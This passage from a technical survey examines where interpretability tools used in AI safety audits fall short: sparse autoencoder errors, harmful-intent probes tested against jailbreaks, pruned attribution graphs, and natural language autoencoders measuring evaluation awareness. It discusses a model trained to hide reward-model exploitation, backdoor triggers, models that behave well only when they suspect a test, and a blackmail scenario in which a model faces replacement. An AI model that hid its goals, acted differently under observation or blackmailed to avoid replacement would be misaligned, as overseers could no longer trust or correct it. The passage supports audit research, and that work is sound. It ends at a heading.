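Engels and colleagues think the linearly predictable part of the error contains features that the SAE hasn't learned yet. This fits O'Neill and colleagues' finding that the error of their medical SAEs on medical text was less linearly predictable than that of general SAEs. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features was fixed, so larger dictionaries may never remove it. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part, the one for the nonlinear part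 left a larger fraction of the variance unexplained (0.59 against 0.54), and its features were harder to interpret.

The SAE may introduce some of the nonlinear part of the error itself, so not all of it is necessarily information from the model. This part still affects behaviour, since each part of the error raised prediction loss roughly in proportion to its size. Some of that rise may occur because later layers weren't trained on reconstructed activations. Engels (2025), in *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the SAE fixed and retrained the model around it, which cut the extra loss by 30 to 55 percent. The rise in loss therefore doesn't measure only lost information.

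### Direct probes and SAE probes

Researchers use probes to test whether a particular piece of information survives reconstruction. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, using weights learned from labelled examples to separate activations with a property from those without it. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They compared probes on the activation itself with probes that could use only what an SAE had captured.

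The training prompts were harmful requests from one dataset and harmless ones from another, some of them with jailbreaks added. The hardest test used datasets and jailbreaks that were not in the probes' training data. It also included harmless requests that contain harmful text, such as requests for synonyms of its key words. A prompt counted as harmful even if a jailbreak made the model comply. The score is the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher reading than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

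| | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | New datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the direct probe | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Drop when the probe uses the SAE's reconstruction | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Drop with an SAE further trained on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The reconstruction lost almost nothing on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar ones it raised the chance of ranking a pair wrongly from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. Smith and colleagues also built probes from individual features. The best single feature couldn't properly separate even the training prompts. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the direct probe on the unfamiliar prompts.

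These results distinguish two ways in which a list of features can fail to show harmful intent. The information may be spread across many features, each carrying a little of it. A search for one feature labelled "harmful intent" then finds nothing, but a probe on the whole reconstruction works, as it did on the familiar prompts. Alternatively, the SAE may have left the information in the error, in which case no combination of features recovers it and the auditor has to go back to the original activation. The 0.048 drop suggests, but doesn't prove, that some of the information was missing from the features. The probe trained on reconstructions may instead have learned a pattern that worked for the training prompts, even though the reconstructions still contained a better one. Training a probe on reconstructions of the unfamiliar prompts would help to determine which explanation is right.

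The comparison is also biased in favour of direct probes. Smith and colleagues learned from SAE features that only their harmless prompts contained questions. Any probe could have exploited this flaw, and they corrected it before the final tests. Without the SAE, the direct probe might have learned to detect question marks. Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues in *rakuten sae probes for pii detection*, a post about detecting personal information, that such studies underrate SAEs because they mostly use clean labels and test data similar to the training data. That objection applies less to DeepMind's test, which used new datasets and jailbreaks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a study of many more datasets, found that SAE probes sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results.

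SAEs can reveal a problem nobody has thought of, as the question marks show, whereas direct probes can't because they need labelled examples of the property. For a known risk such as harmful intent, however, DeepMind's results give an auditor little reason to rely on SAE features alone when a direct probe takes little compute and is more accurate.

### Probing the error

An auditor can test for missing information by training a probe on the error vector $e$, using the same labelled examples as for the probes on $x$ and $\hat{x}$. If the error contains no information about the property, the probe should do no better than chance on new examples.

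*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (2026) applies this check to privacy by testing whether a model's activations reveal that a given document was in its fine-tuning data. Detectors trained on SAE reconstructions were weaker than detectors trained on the full activations, and detectors trained on the error recovered much of the lost signal. The error was more revealing than the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and SAE, which covered six model families. Document length, word counts, activation size and chance (tested by shuffling the labels) didn't explain the result. A developer who removed every SAE feature related to a private document could therefore leave evidence that the model was fine-tuned on it.

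A probe can find a concept in the reconstruction error even when the SAE's features also capture it. If a concept adds 10 along some direction and the SAE reconstructs 8, the remaining 2 can still be enough for a perfect probe. Judging whether the features lack the information therefore requires probe results on both the reconstruction and the error.

| Probe on the activation | Probe on the reconstruction | Probe on the error | Likely explanation |
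|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Fails | The features contain the information, in one feature or spread over several |
| Works | Works | Works | The features contain it, but the SAE rebuilds it incompletely |
| Works | Fails | Works | The information is missing from the features |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The layer has no linear trace of the property, or the examples are unsuitable |

A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses. To check for this, the auditor can run the model on the reconstruction, add back only the part of the error that lies along the probe's direction, and see whether the original behaviour returns. In the invented refusal example, this would restore every refusal.

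### Error nodes

Attribution graphs show reconstruction error as error nodes. These nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher tracing a cause backwards has to stop when they reach one.

Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's reconstruction errors back so that the graph's calculation matches the model's output exactly on the prompt they study. This match is not evidence that the features explain the output, because it would be exact however bad the transcoder was. Without the correction, their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the model on only half of a set of test prompts. Separate completeness scores estimate how much of a graph's influence comes from features and how much from errors.

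Reconstruction errors can hide the computation an auditor needs to see. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request to write malware that was disguised with garbled spelling and capitals. Features related to refusal were active where the assistant's reply began, but almost all the nodes on the disguised part of the prompt were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The model may have deciphered the request and recognised it as malware, or it may have reacted to the strange spelling. The difference matters to an auditor because a model that only reacts to strange spelling could comply with a neater disguise.

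Ameisen and colleagues don't find the errors surprising, because the prompt was unlike the text that transcoders usually handle. Such errors are a problem for safety audits because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual text on purpose.

Errors can also matter on ordinary sentences. *what is the functional role of sae errors*, a 2025 post on preliminary work from the training programme AI Safety Camp, examines how Gemma 2 2B chooses a verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". The verb has to agree with "girls", not "assistants". The researchers scored the circuit's performance so that 1 matched the full model and 0 meant that every part of it was replaced by its average. Replacing the error nodes on the last token with their averages, in all but the final two layers, lowered the score to 0.13. When the researchers kept those replacements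 but restored about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 to their normal values, the score rose to roughly 0.8.

The errors in earlier layers evidently helped produce those later features. The errors may contain partial steps of a calculation that becomes a recognisable feature only after several layers have contributed. A reader of the post suggested instead that removing the errors disrupts later layers by giving them unfamiliar input, whatever the errors contain. However, inserting the error from a sentence with the other kind of subject pushed the model towards the other form of the verb. This counts against the reader's explanation, because an error without information about the subject would not have that effect.

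## Components and pathways cut from attribution graphs

Error nodes show where an attribution graph's explanation stops, but two other omissions are not visible in the finished graph. Software deletes the nodes and edges with the smallest estimated influence, and the method leaves out effects that work by changing where the model attends.

### How influence is calculated

An edge in an attribution graph represents only one node's direct effect on another. A feature can also act through other features, so before pruning, Ameisen and colleagues estimate each node's total influence on the output over every path. An invented example graph has one prompt token, two features called F and G, two error nodes and one output.

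| Node | Incoming edge weights | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| F | token +3, error −1 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| G | token +2, F +2 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Output | F +6, G −2, error +2 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |

Each share is the absolute value of a weight divided by the sum of the absolute values of all weights into that node, so every node's input shares sum to 1. A path's strength is the product of the shares along it. F supplies 0.6 of the output's input directly. It also supplies half of G's input, and G supplies 0.2 of the output's, so F's total influence is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.7. G's influence is 0.2. When all influence is traced back to its origin, the token accounts for 0.625 of the output and the error nodes for the other 0.375.

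Real graphs have far too many paths to list, so the software uses matrices. Let $A$ hold the shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Then $A$ contains the paths of one step, $A^2$ the paths of two steps, and so on. Their sum is

$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$,

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because effects run only forwards through the model, so no path can loop. If the graph includes several candidate output tokens, the software averages a node's influence on them, weighted by their probabilities.

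Removing the signs keeps G in the ranking even though G lowers the output. It also makes influence different from net effect. A feature that raises the output by 5 along one path and lowers it by 5 along another has no net effect, but it can rank near the top.

### Pruning and the scores for what remains

The software then keeps the most influential nodes until they account for 80 percent of total influence. It scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share by the influence of the node it points to, and keeps the edges that make up 98 percent of the total. This typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and edges about 500-fold. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary. They chose them by hand to keep important paths while making the graph small enough to read. For long prompts, the software may never build the whole graph. It works backwards from the output, follows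 only the most influential nodes found so far, and stops at a set number of nodes.

Two scores describe how much of the computation a graph covers. Completeness is the average share of a node's input that comes from features and tokens instead of errors, with influential nodes counting for more. In the invented graph it is

$\dfrac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 1}{1 + 0.7 + 0.2} \approx 0.80$.

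Replacement, a stricter measure, is the share of the output's influence that traces all the way back to the prompt rather than ending at an error node. Here it is 0.625.

Ameisen and colleagues give similar figures for a graph of the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which their 18-layer research model completes with "telephone". They built it with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and can write to every later one. Completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61. A separate transcoder for each layer gave almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. Path length probably explains much of the gap. If 80 percent of the input at every step comes from features, a two-step path keeps 64 percent of its influence and a four-step path only 41 percent. A tool can therefore raise its replacement score by finding shorter paths, even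 if the model doesn't use them.

When researchers score a pruned graph, they count the deleted nodes as errors. Deleting G from the invented graph lowers the completeness score from 0.80 to 0.66 and the replacement score from 0.625 to 0.45, and removes the only feature that opposed the output. Ameisen and colleagues report how the pruning threshold affected the graph for one real prompt, in which the model completes an invented organisation's name with the acronym "IASG".

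| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55 removes about three quarters of it and lowers completeness by 17 points. That is a good tradeoff for someone looking for the main mechanism, but an auditor looking for a minor contributor may miss it because it could be among the 181 removed nodes.

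The simplified diagrams in publications are usually even smaller. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score these diagrams, which often leave out "boring" but necessary features, such as one for "this is a math problem". As a more principled method, they suggest ignoring features that are active on every prompt in a family. But if all the prompts in an audit come from a safety evaluation, a feature for recognising evaluations would be active on every one, so this method could remove a feature that auditors need to see.

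Size was also a problem for earlier circuits. Marks and colleagues built theirs from SAE features and scored them for faithfulness, on a scale where 1 means the circuit performs the task as well as the full model. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the circuits they actually interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

### Accounting for a whole graph

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) adapts attribution graphs to image generators and records where the missing part went. It mainly studies FLUX.1 [schnell], which processes the prompt's words and the image's patches in two separate streams. Each graph explains the input to a single feature, such as one for red regions, rather than the whole image. Before the software drops anything, the contributions add up exactly to that input, apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the prompt,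 so any later shortfall can be measured.

Features in the pruned graph accounted for 46 percent of what drove target features in the image stream, so someone reading only the named features would see less than half. Error nodes accounted for 30 percent, the model's raw inputs for 12 percent, and about 12 percent was lost to thresholds and pruning. For targets in the text stream, features accounted for 84 percent, so a single coverage figure for the method would have been misleading.

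Pruning removed more than half of the nodes and nine tenths of the edges but increased the average accounting error by only about 4 percentage points, so it wasn't the main source of loss. Some of the 30 percent in error nodes comes from the transcoders' reconstruction errors. The rest comes from features that the software found but didn't trace further, because it stops after 1,000 calculations, or about 40 minutes on a high-end processor. Mazur and colleagues also tested limits of 500 and 1,500. The higher limit roughly doubled the size of the pruned graphs, from 317 nodes to 652, but improved their correlation with ablation results only from 0.66 to 0.69.

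Mazur and colleagues' graphs also add up each feature's contributions from all positions in the image. This keeps the total correct, but a feature that raises the target in one corner and lowers it in another can have an edge close to zero. They save a map of where each feature was active, but it doesn't show these opposing effects. The transcoders cover only 16 of the model's 57 blocks, so the graphs don't show what later blocks do with the feature.

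### Why low attribution need not mean low importance

Pruning relies on the assumption that a component with little estimated influence matters little. The simplest exception is redundancy. Let the output be $y = \max(a, b)$, with $a = b = 1$. Setting either one to zero leaves $y$ at 1, but setting both to zero takes $y$ to zero. An auditor who ablated them one at a time would conclude that neither has any effect, although together they produce the entire output.

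Gradients can produce the same error. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.9, a small change in $b$ doesn't alter the output $y$, so $b$ gets an attribution of zero. But if the auditor removed $a$, $b$ would keep $y$ at 0.9. In a language model, $a$ and $b$ might be two features that can each trigger a refusal. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 100 features form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Ameisen and colleagues usually test groups of similar features together, which helps when the backups are similar enough to end up in the same group.

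A backup can also stay inactive until the component it replaces is removed. Suppose one feature adds 5 to the score for refusing and suppresses a second feature. When a researcher ablates the first, the second switches on and adds 4, so the score falls by only 1. Researchers call this self-repair. Ameisen and colleagues mention it as one reason an ablation may have less effect than a graph predicts. The default graph would omit the second feature because it was inactive on the original prompt.

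Pruning can remove many small effects that add up to a large one. Suppose ten features each have 8 percent of the influence on an output and another 400 have 0.05 percent each. Pruning at 80 percent keeps the ten and deletes the 400. If five of the ten promote the output and five suppress it equally strongly, their effects cancel. The deleted features then determine the result if they all promote the output.

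Real features often share their work in this way. In the "DAG" example, Ameisen and colleagues found six features for saying D as the first letter but only one for saying A as the second. Reversing that one feature had little effect on the output. Steering it five times as strongly did have an effect, so the weak result at normal strength didn't mean that the feature was irrelevant. (Steering that strong also takes the model outside its usual range, which makes the second result harder to interpret.)

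*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) tests this more systematically. It splits the weights of a small language model, rather than its activations, into simple components and trains a second network to mark the ones that matter for each token. Training required the model's output to stay close to the original when any combination of unmarked components was removed, including combinations that an algorithm chose to do the most damage. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 when this algorithm searched for about 20 steps and 40.2 when it searched for 320. Some sets of supposedly unimportant components therefore change the output drastically when removed together, even in a method designed to prevent this.

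Bushnaq and colleagues would like the method to be more robust, but they don't think perfect robustness is necessary or desirable. Someone searching hard enough can exploit random interference in parts of the model that play almost no role in normal use, and a description that included all of those parts would be very long. Which combinations matter depends on how the explanation will be used. A developer planning to delete a group of components needs to know the effect of removing the whole group, and individual scores can't establish that.

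The same paper distinguishes an attribution graph from a computational graph. An attribution graph records how strongly one node influenced another on a given prompt. A computational graph records the rule that connects them, which a reader could use to calculate the output. With $a = b = 1$, the rules $y = \max(a, b)$ and $y = (a + b)/2$ both give 1, and an attribution graph could show two equal edges for both. Setting $a$ to 0 gives 1 under the first rule and 0.5 under the second. Bushnaq and colleagues say this limitation applies to the attribution graphs in their own paper, which they still consider useful as a basic picture of how information flows.

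### What frozen attention leaves out

Attribution can also go wrong at attention heads. A head divides its attention among earlier tokens according to their scores, and it is saturated when one token gets nearly all of it. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that gradients through a saturated head systematically underestimate the effect of ablation. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, and a feature gives one of them a score 8 points higher. That token gets 99.97 percent of the attention. Small changes in its score barely change its share, so a gradient estimate predicts that removing the feature would lower the share by about 0.3 percentage points. The true fall is 50 points, because the two tokens would then have equal scores.

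Ameisen and colleagues avoid this error by holding attention fixed, but their graphs then omit every effect that features have on attention. They give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends at the word "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku follows with "Sally". Researchers studying small models have explained this behaviour by induction heads, which find an earlier appearance of the current word and attend to whatever followed it. The attribution graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led the model to say "Sally". It omits the interesting part, which is the match between the two appearances of "Aunt". Older methods could find this match, so Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method might count as a step backwards in this case.

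An expert can fill the gap for "Aunt Sally" from memory, but not the gap in the graph for the multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. Ameisen and colleagues investigated by hand and found three features that seem to fire on the correct option in such questions. Interventions showed that they play a crucial role. The researchers suspect that these features work by drawing the model's attention to the correct option. If so, the graph could not show their effect, however important it was.

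The same thing could happen in an audit. If a feature for recognising tests made the model attend to the safety rules in its instructions, the graph would show the rules leading to a cautious answer, but not that the feature had directed attention to them. The standard checks might also miss this, because Ameisen and colleagues also keep attention at its original values when they perturb features to validate a graph.

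Adding attention to the graphs is difficult because an attention score depends on what is present at two tokens. If 100 features are active at each token, a single head's score involves 10,000 pairs of features. Several heads may also perform one function together, so that none of them can be understood alone. Bushnaq and colleagues report that Kamath and colleagues have since extended attribution graphs to attention layers, but without finding units that span several heads. The components that Bushnaq and colleagues learned from the weights usually span several heads, though so far this has been shown only in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters.

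### Circuits that skip steps

Pruning and frozen attention remove parts of a model's calculation from an attribution graph. A transcoder can also replace the calculation with a different one that gives the same result. For example, Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability publication, describes a one-layer model that computes absolute values using two simple neurons, and a transcoder trained to match it can produce the right outputs by another mechanism.

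*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, shows this with a two-step calculation. The researchers set a small network's weights by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs, and the second checks whether both are true. The researchers then trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs.

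With enough pressure to use few features, the transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without ever activating a feature in the second. According to the researchers' longer write-up, four first-layer features each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and four more detected that one of the XORs was false. These features formed a lookup table that produced the final answer directly. A graph made from them would make the second layer's calculation look unnecessary, but the real network can't produce the answer without it. A separate transcoder for each layer recovered the two steps.

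The training penalty favours the shortcut because it depends on the length of the single vector formed by concatenating everything a feature writes to later layers. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the combined length is $\sqrt{4} = 2$, whereas four separate features, each writing one of those vectors, would have a total of 4. Once an early feature is active, letting it write to more layers adds less to the penalty than activating a new feature later.

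The evidence from real models is indirect. Cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 small often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the contribution to the output came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder, but it was spread fairly evenly across layers with per-layer transcoders.

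The two tools also led to different accounts of how Gemma completes the MIT software licence, where "sell" follows a list of verbs. The per-layer graph contained features for words about selling and features for lists of present-tense verbs, which suggests that the model combines memory of the licence with general grammar. The cross-layer graph looked like pure memorisation, and the researchers found no counterpart to the verb features in it. The verb features seem to be real, because they fired on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of verbs and on none of 20 controls, and steering against them changed "sell" to "selling". Similar steering also worked on a licence the researchers had made up.

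Nobody knows Gemma's true mechanism, though, and the researchers accept that the cross-layer graph might be right. A lookup table is also unusually easy for a network with only 16 inputs. In the discussion of the write-up, one reader objected that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it makes wrong predictions on new inputs. The researchers consider faithfulness a stronger requirement, since two different procedures for multiplication can agree on every input. Their most promising remedy is to penalize a feature separately for each layer it writes to. Another reader had tried something similar on Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers.

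Ameisen and colleagues had already described this trade-off in 2025. For a prompt about capital cities, a per-layer graph contained a chain of seven steps, all features for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. This makes the graph much easier to read and less likely to break if one link is missing. But in the per-layer graph, features for Copenhagen and Denmark also reinforced each other from layer to layer, which the cross-layer graph could not show. Paths in the cross-layer graph averaged 2.3 steps instead of 3.7, and shorter paths also raise the replacement score.

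### Circuits that change with the sample

Even a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour may depend on the prompts and settings used to find it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this dependence in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* for EAP-IG, a method that finds one circuit for a whole task. EAP-IG compares normal prompts with altered ones, for instance with a name swapped, and estimates how much each connection between components contributes to the difference in the answer. The highest-scoring connections form the circuit.

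One study ran EAP-IG on three simple tasks and three models: GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. It compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections found in both circuits divided by the number found in at least one.

| Change between runs | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from the same set | 0.561 | 0.440 |
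| New set of prompts from the same source | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Prompts paraphrased | 0.799 | 0.150 |

For two circuits of 20 connections each, an index of 0.561 means they share about 14 and each has about 6 of its own. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model. Resampling repeats some prompts and leaves out about a third of them, which probably makes each sample less varied and may explain why resampling was more disruptive than new prompts.

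The choice of settings mattered even more. Méloux and colleagues tried seven configurations with a Llama model on a year-comparison task. Six produced circuits with nearly the same error, 0.19 or 0.20, but they had between 10 and 28 connections, and their overlap with the most typical circuit ranged from less than 9 percent to 100 percent. The error rate was therefore no basis for preferring one of these circuits over another, and a component missing from one might well be present in the next.

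These circuits connect whole attention heads and layers across many prompts, so the figures don't transfer directly to graphs of transcoder features on a single prompt. The circuits for GPT-2 were also more stable than those for the larger Llama models, so a method tested first on a small model may look more stable than it would on a larger one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, proposes a common framework for evaluating such claims and lists false confidence from partial understanding as a risk.

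### Graphs as hypotheses

Ameisen and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses to test, so an incomplete graph can still be a good one. Several groups have since re-implemented the method for open models, and Neuronpedia reports that they reproduced many of the original findings.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs on 20 prompts by ablating every feature in the graph and measuring the change in downstream features. A graph's influence value for a pair of features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In the examples they plotted, relatively few pairs combined low influence with a large effect, the error that would make pruning dangerous.

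This is good evidence that influence is a sensible basis for pruning, but it covers only part of the risk. The researchers ablated one feature at a time, so redundant features could look unimportant in both the graph and the test. The test also couldn't include anything missing from the dictionary. With attention fixed, an ablation is almost bound to confirm a direct edge, because the edge and the test rely on the same fixed connection. The test is more informative about whether the effect then continues through further features as the graph predicts.

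Mazur and colleagues compared attribution graphs with simpler ways of finding features. They wanted to stop an image generator from painting objects in their usual colour when the prompt asks for another, such as painting a stop sign red when the prompt asks for a white one. They suppressed the feature for red and three others, and a rater who didn't know which method had chosen the three judged the images. The object had the requested colour in 82.1 percent of images when the three came from the graph and in 76.7 percent when they were features that tend to be active at the same time as the one for red, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Suppressing the graph's features destroyed the object in 13.8 percent of images, compared with 21.7 percent for the other method.

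A graph's reliability also depends on the length of the path. Ameisen and colleagues made the same perturbations in the real model and in the imitation that underlies the graph, then compared the effects layer by layer. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Over more layers the discrepancies grew, especially in the size of the effects, and larger dictionaries did slightly worse. The two models agreed better in the individual case studies, partly because the researchers usually perturbed whole groups of features, tried several layers and reported the layer with the largest effect.

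## Plain-language readouts of activations

Feature lists and attribution graphs take experience to read, and someone has to label the features first. Newer tools describe an activation directly in words. The most ambitious, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), produces a few short paragraphs about a single activation. Anthropic published it in May 2026, after using it in safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. An NLA's paragraphs look like a complete account of what the model was thinking, so readers can easily miss how much of the activation they leave out.

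### How researchers train an NLA

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build an NLA from two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in its prompt, in the position of a word, and describes it in four or five snippets of text. The reconstructor reads only this description and tries to rebuild the activation. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $R(z)$ the reconstruction, training minimises the average squared error

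$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2$.

Untrained copies can't do this, because the verbalizer hasn't been trained to read an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore start by cutting passages at random points, asking Claude Opus 4.5 to guess what a model would be thinking about at each cut, and training both copies on the guesses. This usually brings the fraction of variance explained (FVE) to between 0.3 and 0.4.

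Reinforcement learning then improves the verbalizer by rewarding it more the closer the reconstruction comes to the original activation. A penalty helps keep the text readable. Meanwhile, the reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the amount of training. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

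This procedure rewards truth only indirectly, when a true description makes the activation easier to rebuild. Sometimes it clearly does. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the line break between them already mentioned a rabbit several times. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description and changed related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model along the difference between the two outputs. With strong enough steering, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings, although the steering worked only about half the time.

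The same description also quoted a line about "wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt, and it presented this invented quotation in the same style as the real plan.

### What the text leaves out

An NLA's text can't convey an activation's length, because the researchers rescale every activation to length 1. The activations (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8), so the verbalizer receives the same input for both. FVE doesn't measure this loss, since the researchers calculate it on the rescaled activations. Much of the loss may be harmless, because a language model's layers usually rescale their input before using it. But length affects how easily later layers can change an activation's direction. Adding a vector of length 5 at right angles turns an activation of length 10 by about 27 degrees, and one of length 100 by only about 3. Gemma 3 27B occasionally produces activations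 far longer than usual, and a reader couldn't recognise them from the NLA's text.

An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 also means that the reconstruction misses 20 to 40 percent of the variance. The missing part could easily include something important because, as with SAEs, a direction that holds 1 percent of the variance can determine whether a model refuses a request. However, FVE measures only indirectly what a human reader misses. The text may mention something that the reconstructor fails to turn back into numbers, or it may contain a hidden code that only the reconstructor can use.

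Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a hidden code by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes lowered FVE only slightly, which suggests that the reconstructor relies on the ordinary meaning of the words. Shortening a description to two or three sentences lowered FVE substantially. An auditor who has another model summarise NLA descriptions therefore gets less information than the published FVE suggests.

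Each NLA covers a single layer, typically about two-thirds of the way through the model. The choice of layer affected what NLAs revealed about a model organism based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its developers had trained it to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to hide this. An NLA for a layer just before the midpoint produced terms related to reward models. NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual biases but never reward models. An auditor who had only the NLAs for the later layer would have learned about the model's odd habits but not the motive behind them.

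The compute required limits how many tokens an auditor can examine. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider describing every token impractical for transcripts longer than roughly 10,000 tokens, and transcripts in real audits are often longer. The verbalizer's output is also partly random, so a second description of the same activation may mention something the first omitted.

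The model may be unable to put some information into words. For example, a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger for a certain behaviour, may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are unsure how serious this limitation is and report that it hasn't obviously hindered their audits. But the limitation would be hard to notice, because the verbalizer would still write four or five snippets about something else.

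### Measuring unspoken suspicion of a test

NLAs appeal to auditors because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested on seven alignment and nine capability evaluations. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls, and obtained an NLA description for each. A second model judged whether each description referred to a test. The researchers counted the model as aware of being tested in a transcript if at least one description did. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97 percent of the 186 descriptions they had graded by hand.

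The researchers used real conversations as a control. Two of 50 internal coding transcripts were marked as showing awareness of being tested, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated this 4 percent rate as the approximate noise level. Measured awareness exceeded 5 percent on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned a test in its output. Anthropic reports rates of 16 percent on a test of destructive coding and 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, compared with less than 1 percent for ordinary Claude.ai conversations.

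Marking a transcript because of one description in 50 makes the method vulnerable to rare errors. If a share $f$ of descriptions wrongly referred to a test, and the errors were independent, the share of transcripts wrongly marked would be

$1 - (1 - f)^{50}$.

An error rate of 0.1 percent per description would mark about 5 percent of transcripts, and a rate of 1 percent would mark about 40 percent. The low figure for Claude.ai shows that such errors are very rare in ordinary conversations. They could be more common in evaluations, because the verbalizer is itself a language model and might recognise a popular benchmark from a coding problem's format even if the model under study had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could draw conclusions that go beyond the activation.

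Since nobody can observe what the model believes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measurement changed when the belief ought to change. Steering the model towards awareness of a test raised the measured rate on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic, for instance by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone in a laboratory. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the changes were small enough to be noise. These results support comparisons between evaluations, but they don't establish that a rate of 20 percent means the model suspects a test 20 percent of the time, and the researchers warn against reading it that way.

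### Less awareness than the model stated aloud

One of the 16 evaluations gave the opposite result. Across all its transcripts, the NLA measured less awareness of being tested than the model had expressed in its own words. This evaluation tests whether the model will blackmail Kyle, an engineer at a simulated company, after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail without mentioning a test, while an NLA description included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". A reader who saw only that transcript could take it as a success for the method.

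At least some transcripts in which the model openly mentioned a test must therefore have received no mark. These are unusually clear false negatives, because the model's own statement is evidence of what the NLA missed.

Sampling is the most likely cause. The responses ran to several thousand tokens, and the model discussed its suspicion in only a small part of them. If 20 tokens in a response of 3,000 would reveal the suspicion, a random sample of 50 tokens would miss them all about 72 percent of the time.

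More sampling might not solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA descriptions didn't mention a test even at tokens right next to the model's statement. The model may have represented the suspicion at a different layer or in the part of the activation that the NLA doesn't capture, but the researchers leave the question open. The result also makes the other 15 evaluations harder to interpret. On the six where measured awareness stayed at or below 5 percent, the model may have been unaware of the test, or the NLA may have missed its awareness as it did in the blackmail transcripts.

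### Invented claims

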